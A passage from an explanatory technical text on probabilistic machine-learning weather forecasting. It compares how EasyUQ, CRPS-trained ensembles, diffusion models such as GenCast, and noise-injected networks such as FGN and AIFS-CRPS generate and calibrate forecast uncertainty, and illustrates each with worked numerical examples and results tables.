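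$$\hat F_t(z)=\min_{k\le t}\;\max_{\ell\ge t}\;\frac{1}{\ell-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{\ell}\mathbf{1}\{y_i\le z\}$$

Statisticians call this isotonic regression. It has no settings to tune, and its distributions have the lowest CRPS on the past cases of any that satisfy the assumption. Bülte and colleagues fitted it separately for every grid point and lead time, using about 1,460 past days for each.

The second method is a small neural network that outputs the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a normal distribution. Its inputs are Pangu-Weather's forecasts of several variables at a grid point, plus five learned numbers that describe the location. Training minimises the CRPS, which for a normal distribution has an exact formula:

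$$\text{CRPS}=\sigma\left\{z\left[2\Phi(z)-1\right]+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right\},\quad z=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution function and the density of a standard normal variable. If the predicted mean is off by 2 °C, the score is 2.00 for a predicted standard deviation of zero, 1.45 for 1 °C, 1.20 for 2 °C and 1.67 for 6 °C. A standard deviation that is too small or too large raises the score, so the network learns from its past errors how wide to make the distribution.

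The table shows how far each method's average CRPS was above or below that of IFS ENS over Europe in 2022. Negative values mean the method was better.

| | EasyUQ, 6–48 h | Network, 6–48 h | EasyUQ, 48–120 h | Network, 48–120 h | EasyUQ, beyond 120 h | Network, beyond 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z500 | +9% | −3% | +12% | +7% | +15% | +12% |
| Temperature at 850 hPa | 0% | −5% | +9% | +5% | +17% | +11% |
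| Temperature at 2 m | −25% | −28% | −8% | −11% | +8% | +5% |
| West–east wind at 10 m | −2% | −6% | +9% | +7% | +10% | +9% |

In the first two days, the network beat IFS ENS on all four variables. Between two and five days, both methods stayed ahead only on 2-metre temperature, and beyond five days they were behind on all four.

These two methods fell behind later because they use only one forecast. Poor calibration was not the cause, since they were the best calibrated in the study. By day 6, an ensemble's mean has averaged out features on which its members disagree, and its spread is larger on uncertain days. EasyUQ gives the same distribution whenever the forecast value is the same, so it cannot distinguish the town's safe day from its dangerous one. The network can use the other variables at the grid point, but not the surrounding weather. Beyond 120 hours, Pangu-Weather ensembles perturbed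 with differences between past states overtook both methods, although the ensembles' spread was much smaller than their error.

Part of the early lead also comes from how the forecasts were compared. Both methods learn to remove systematic differences from ERA5, which serves as the truth, while Bülte and colleagues used the IFS ENS forecasts without this correction. They describe a corrected IFS ENS as the natural benchmark, but their study does not include one.

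### Forecasting a distribution directly

A network can also learn the distribution directly from weather data, without using an existing forecast. Garg and colleagues did this by changing the last layer and the loss of the basic network from their dropout test. One version forecasts the mean and variance of a normal distribution and trains on the CRPS formula above. The other divides the range of possible values into 50 bins and forecasts a probability for each. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct bin.

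| Three-day forecasts | Z500 | Temperature at 850 hPa | Temperature at 2 m | Rain in 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-skill ratio, mean and variance | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 | – |
| Spread-skill ratio, bins | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| CRPS, mean and variance | 142.7 m²/s² | 0.90 °C | 0.70 °C | – |
| CRPS, bins | 142.6 m²/s² | 0.87 °C | 0.65 °C | 0.47 mm |

For Z500, dropout had reached a ratio of only 0.40. The two new versions more than doubled it, but their mean forecasts were no more accurate, with errors of 315 and 327 m²/s² against 313 for dropout. The gain therefore came from learning the size of the errors.

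A normal distribution has a single peak, so if a storm will bring winds of either 10 or 30 m/s, it gives the highest probability to winds around 20 m/s, which won't occur. Bins can represent two peaks, but their width limits the forecast's precision. Temperatures differ by about 100 °C between the poles and the deserts, so Garg and colleagues had the binned network forecast the change over three days, which varies less, instead of the final value. Its bins for Z500 were still roughly 200 m²/s² wide, which may be why its mean was slightly less accurate. They also trained a separate binned network for each variable, which makes the two versions harder to compare. A normal distribution fits rain badly, and their attempts to train with a more suitable formula failed.

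### Why separate distributions do not make a weather map

All four of these methods forecast each grid point separately, so they don't capture how the outcomes at neighbouring points are related. Suppose a river basin covers 36 grid cells, and the rain in each has a standard deviation of 10 mm. If the cells get wet or stay dry together, the basin average also has a standard deviation of 10 mm. If they vary independently, it is 1.7 mm. Each cell's distribution is the same in both cases, but a flood is more likely in the first. Drawing a random value for each cell separately would assume the second case and produce a speckled map.

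Bülte and colleagues describe two established ways to restore the connections. In ensemble copula coupling, forecasters draw 50 values from the distribution at each point and assign them in the order of a physics-based ensemble, so the member that was wettest at that point gets the wettest value, and so on. This requires the physics-based ensemble that the neural model was meant to do without. The Schaake shuffle takes the order from past observations instead, so its connections come from other days.

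### How two members teach a network to spread

Models trained to produce an ensemble avoid this problem because each member is a complete map. Most now train on the CRPS of only two members at a time. The loss, as in U-Cast, is the fair CRPS of the pair, which is their average absolute error minus half the difference between them. Suppose that the forecasts are 12 and 15 °C and the truth is 17 °C. Raising the upper forecast by 1 °C cuts the average error by 0.5 and increases half the difference by 0.5, so the loss falls by 1. Raising the lower one by 1 °C cuts both terms by 0.5, so the loss does not change. Training therefore pulls only the nearer forecast towards the truth, whereas absolute error alone would pull both.

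Over many cases, this favours the real distribution. Take the storm that brings 10 or 30 m/s with equal chances, and let each of the two runs pick one of two values at random:

| Wind forecast by each run | Average loss (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Always 20 m/s | 10 |
| 15 or 25 m/s | 7.5 |
| 10 or 30 m/s | 5 |
| 0 or 40 m/s | 10 |

Spread beyond the real range costs more in accuracy than it earns in credit.

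When a model is trained on pairs of forecasts, the fair score gives a loss of zero if one forecast is exactly right, however wrong the other is. The low-precision arithmetic common in training makes such exact matches more likely. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) therefore trained an ensemble version of ECMWF's model on a mix of 95% fair score and 5% uncorrected score. With this mix, a forecast 10 °C from the truth adds 0.125 °C to the loss even when the other is perfect, which is small but enough to pull it back towards the truth.

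This loss also suits training on longer rollouts. When SFNO was trained with squared error, longer rollouts steadily reduced its spread. Lang and colleagues lengthened their training rollouts to three days. *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (2026) describes a model trained on the CRPS of one-day forecasts and then of two-day forecasts. The second stage lowered the error of the ensemble mean at every lead time reported.

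### How a diffusion model draws a forecast

GenCast learns its ensemble spread by training to remove noise, without comparing ensemble members. The network receives the two previous weather states and the change in the weather over 12 hours with random noise added, and it learns to recover the original change. Training covers many noise levels, from barely visible to overwhelming.

To make a forecast, the user starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. At each step the network estimates the clean map, and the sampler moves the noisy map towards that estimate as it lowers the noise level from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$:

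$$x' = D + \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,(x-D)$$

Here $x$ is the noisy value and $D$ the network's estimate. A four-step version for the storm shows how this ends in one outcome. Suppose the random start is 36 m/s:

| Noise level (m/s) | Noisy value | Best estimate of the wind | Value after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36.0 | 21.0 | 28.5 |
| 20 | 28.5 | 22.1 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 25.3 | 24.9 | 25.1 |
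| 5 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 29.7 |

When there is a lot of noise, the value 36 gives almost no information about whether the storm will hit, and the best estimate is close to the average of 20 m/s. As the noise shrinks, 25 becomes much more likely to be 30 with noise added than 10 with noise added, and the estimate moves to 30. A start of 4 m/s would have ended near 10.

The network trains on squared error, the same kind of loss that blurs deterministic forecasts. It still learns a conditional mean, but that mean also depends on the partly denoised map. By the last denoising steps, the map is consistent with only one outcome, so the mean is sharp.

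The real sampler in *GenCast* is more elaborate. It takes 20 steps and 39 passes through the network for every 12 hours of forecast, adding a little fresh noise along the way. A 15-day forecast takes about 8 minutes on one of Google's TPU processors. Models trained on the CRPS need one pass per forecast step. *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (2026) combines the two approaches. It treats ordinary CRPS training as the special case in which noise has wiped out the target, and adds the easier cases, where some of the target remains, as extra training tasks. The resulting model still makes each forecast step in one pass.

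### Added spread against learned spread

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of spread is between GenCast and the best perturbed ensemble its developers could build from the deterministic GraphCast. They trained both models on 0.25° ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018 and ran 50 members of each for 2019. Both ensembles started from ERA5 with perturbations taken from ERA5's own repeated estimates of the weather.

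These perturbations gave GraphCast too little spread, so the team added smooth random noise to its geopotential, temperature and wind. They tried six noise sizes and four length scales and kept the combination with the best CRPS, which was noise correlated over about 1,200 km with a size of 8.5% of each variable's typical six-hour change. Noise correlated over only 30 km did much worse, which is consistent with the tests on Pangu-Weather and its successors. The same additions made GenCast worse.

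GenCast had a better CRPS than the perturbed GraphCast ensemble on 99.6% of combinations of variable, height and lead time. GenCast was significantly better than IFS ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations, whereas the perturbed GraphCast was better than IFS ENS on 27%, mostly at short lead times. GenCast's spread-skill ratio was close to 1 from day 2 or 3 onwards. The GraphCast ensemble had substantially too little spread for almost every variable and lead time, and its rank histograms were U-shaped.

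The gap widened for quantities that depend on several values at once. The team scored forecasts of the highest value of each variable within circles 120 to 3,800 km wide. GenCast beat IFS ENS in 97.6% of cases and the GraphCast ensemble did so in 7.0%, because blur removes the peaks. GraphCast also forecast winds that were too weak at long lead times. If a 10 m/s wind is equally likely to blow from the west or the south, the average of the two wind vectors has a speed of only 7.1 m/s.

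When every GenCast member started from the same ERA5 state instead of a perturbed one, the CRPS hardly changed, and the model still beat IFS ENS on 97% of combinations. Its spread was somewhat smaller after the first two or three days. Most of its uncertainty therefore came from the noise in the sampler.

This comparison still does not isolate the effect of how the spread is generated, because GenCast also has a different network design and takes 12-hour steps instead of GraphCast's 6-hour steps. GraphCast also had unusually little spread in the lagged-ensemble tests, so a less smooth deterministic model might have narrowed the gap. The comparison also did not combine the perturbations with several sets of weights, as NOAA does with the same network. The result shows that tuned starting perturbations were not enough for GraphCast to match GenCast, but it does not show that they would be insufficient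 for every deterministic model.

### Noise inside the network

ECMWF put noise into the network. In the model of Lang and colleagues, each point of the coarser internal grid gets its own random numbers, which rescale the signals passing through it. In forecasts from February to September 2024, the 0.25° version beat IFS ENS by 5–20% for most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere. Its ensemble members kept realistic detail to day 10, whereas the version of AIFS trained on squared error gradually lost it.

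Like the later operational version, this one had too much spread, especially for Z500 outside the tropics, where spread matched error less well than in IFS ENS. The training setup may have contributed, along with the borrowed starting states. During training, both members started from the same unperturbed ERA5 state, so the network's own noise had to account for the whole error, including the part due to errors in ERA5. Suppose the starting state accounts for 1 unit of error variance and everything else for 3. The network learns a variance of 4, the perturbed starting states add another 1, and the ratio of spread to error is √(5/4), or 1.12. Training on perturbed states could prevent this double counting, and Lang and colleagues suggest trying it.

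Google DeepMind's FGN uses far less noise. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) feed the network 32 random numbers per forecast step, and the same 32 act everywhere on the globe. Every difference between two forecasts of about 87 million values each has to come from these numbers. The network cannot vary each grid point separately, so it has to learn patterns that vary together. This is how FGN produces coherent maps even though its loss is computed separately at each point.

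FGN also represents uncertainty about the weights by using four separately trained networks of 180 million weights each, and each network produces a quarter of the members. On forecasts for 2023, scored against ECMWF's operational analysis, the 56-member ensemble beat GenCast across the measures the team examined, and its tropical cyclone tracks were significantly better. Its calibration was generally as good or better. A 15-day forecast takes under a minute on one processor, about an eighth of GenCast's time, although FGN is the larger model and takes twice as many steps. Training took about 490 processor-days for each of the four networks.

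### Retrofitting a trained model

Much of that training goes into learning how weather evolves, which deterministic models have already learned. Developers can therefore start from a trained deterministic network and train it only to predict the spread. U-Cast did this by switching its loss to the CRPS for the last 15% of its training.

Diaconu, Cranmer and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a general method in *Probabilistic Retrofitting of Learned Simulators* and tested it on fluids and other physical systems, though not on weather. They add a small branch that converts random numbers into adjustments of the signals inside the network. The adjustments start close to zero, so the model at first behaves as it did before. Training then continues on the fair CRPS, with small changes to the old weights and larger ones to the new branch.

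The recipe worked on three different network designs. It lowered the CRPS of rollouts by 20–54% compared with the same amount of further training on the old loss. Part of this gain is nearly automatic, because adding the right spread to a single forecast can by itself lower the CRPS by 29%. Larger improvements suggest that the forecasts themselves got better. The error did fall by up to 30%, probably in part because averaging members reduces it.

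For weather, the evidence comes from the Otter model, where retrofitting matched training from scratch on accuracy but not quite on spread. Diaconu and colleagues also found that they could produce several networks with less computation by sharing the retrofitting as well and training separate copies only in the final stage, on rollouts.

*Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025) puts the randomness in the weights instead. It replaces each trained weight with a normal distribution centred on its old value, then trains further on a probabilistic objective. The 48-member ensemble pairs each of eight draws of the weights with each of six perturbed starting states. Researchers can therefore separate the spread caused by the weights from the spread caused by the starting states, as Kühbacher and colleagues did in Lorenz 96.

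### Where learned spread still falls short

The CRPS at each grid point does not measure whether each member is a realistic weather map. An ensemble of maps with independent noise at each point gets the same score as an ensemble of smooth maps if the values at each point have the same distribution. This is the river-basin problem again. In early tests of AIFS-CRPS, the contours of Z500 became visibly wiggly by day 12. The network adds a change to the previous map, so to move a weather system, the network has to remove the system exactly from its old position, and small errors accumulate. Lang and colleagues fixed this by blurring the previous map to a resolution of about 310 km before adding the change.

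McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Climate Emulation at Reduced Cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, changed the loss instead. Their model, from the Allen Institute for AI, is built to simulate both weather and climate. Its loss adds to the CRPS a second score that compares the strength and position of the forecast's waves with the real ones at every wavelength. In rainfall, the smallest features the model can represent kept 86% of their real energy, against 36% in its deterministic predecessor. The team also cut the model to a tenth of its earlier size by compressing the network's largest component, which mainly saves computing.

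In weekly nine-member forecasts for 2020, ACE2.5's ensemble spread was within 4% of its error from day 3 onwards for every variable tested.

Storms are a harder test of realism at a grid spacing of 3 km. In *Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting*, Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026) evaluated HRRRCast, a neural counterpart to the US weather service's 3 km model, HRRR, over seven months of 2026. They used the critical success index, which divides the number of correctly forecast events by all events that were forecast, observed or both. The HRRRCast ensemble mean generally scored higher than HRRR for radar echoes of light to fairly heavy rain, but a single member scored slightly lower than HRRR for the most intense storms. The model predicted the location of storms better than their shape, and at longer lead times it tended to break them into fragments. The critical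 success index does not measure ensemble spread, and a spread-skill ratio at each grid point would miss the fragments, so the forecast storms also need to be examined directly.

An ensemble can also have a good ratio during the forecast but a bad one at the start. The end-to-end ensemble of Almeida and colleagues, from August 2026, builds on Aardvark, a model that takes in raw observations and needs no analysis from a weather service. One part of the network turns the observations into a weather map, to which the team added noise whose size the network learns. A second part makes the forecast with dropout switched on. Seven noise draws with seven dropout runs each give 49 members. The team trained both parts on the fair CRPS.

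Averaged over days 1 to 10, the spread-skill ratio was 0.96, and the ensemble mean's error was 11% lower than the original deterministic model's. On the starting map, however, the ratio averaged only 0.60, so the spread covered only about a third of the error variance. The ratio ranged from 0.43 for Z500 to 0.68 for south–north wind at 10 metres.

The deficit disappears at the first forecast step because dropout supplies most of the spread from then on. Dropout alone would give a ratio of 0.97 at day 1 and 0.92 at day 10, while the observation noise alone would give 0.37 and 0.20. Since training fitted the dropout to the total forecast error, dropout probably makes up for uncertainty that the starting map should have included. Almeida and colleagues want to use the two shares to tell forecasters whether better observations or a better model would help more, and this compensation would make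 the observations look less important than they are. When they checked the split by withholding some observations, the noise in the first part responded as expected.

A model learns the right spread only for the timescales it was trained on. McGibbon and colleagues ran ACE2.5 three times from 1940 to 2025 with observed sea-surface temperatures, using slightly different start dates. In many years, the global average temperature in ERA5 lay well outside the range of the three runs, most often above it. The model varied too little from year to year, although its day-to-day spread was almost exactly right.
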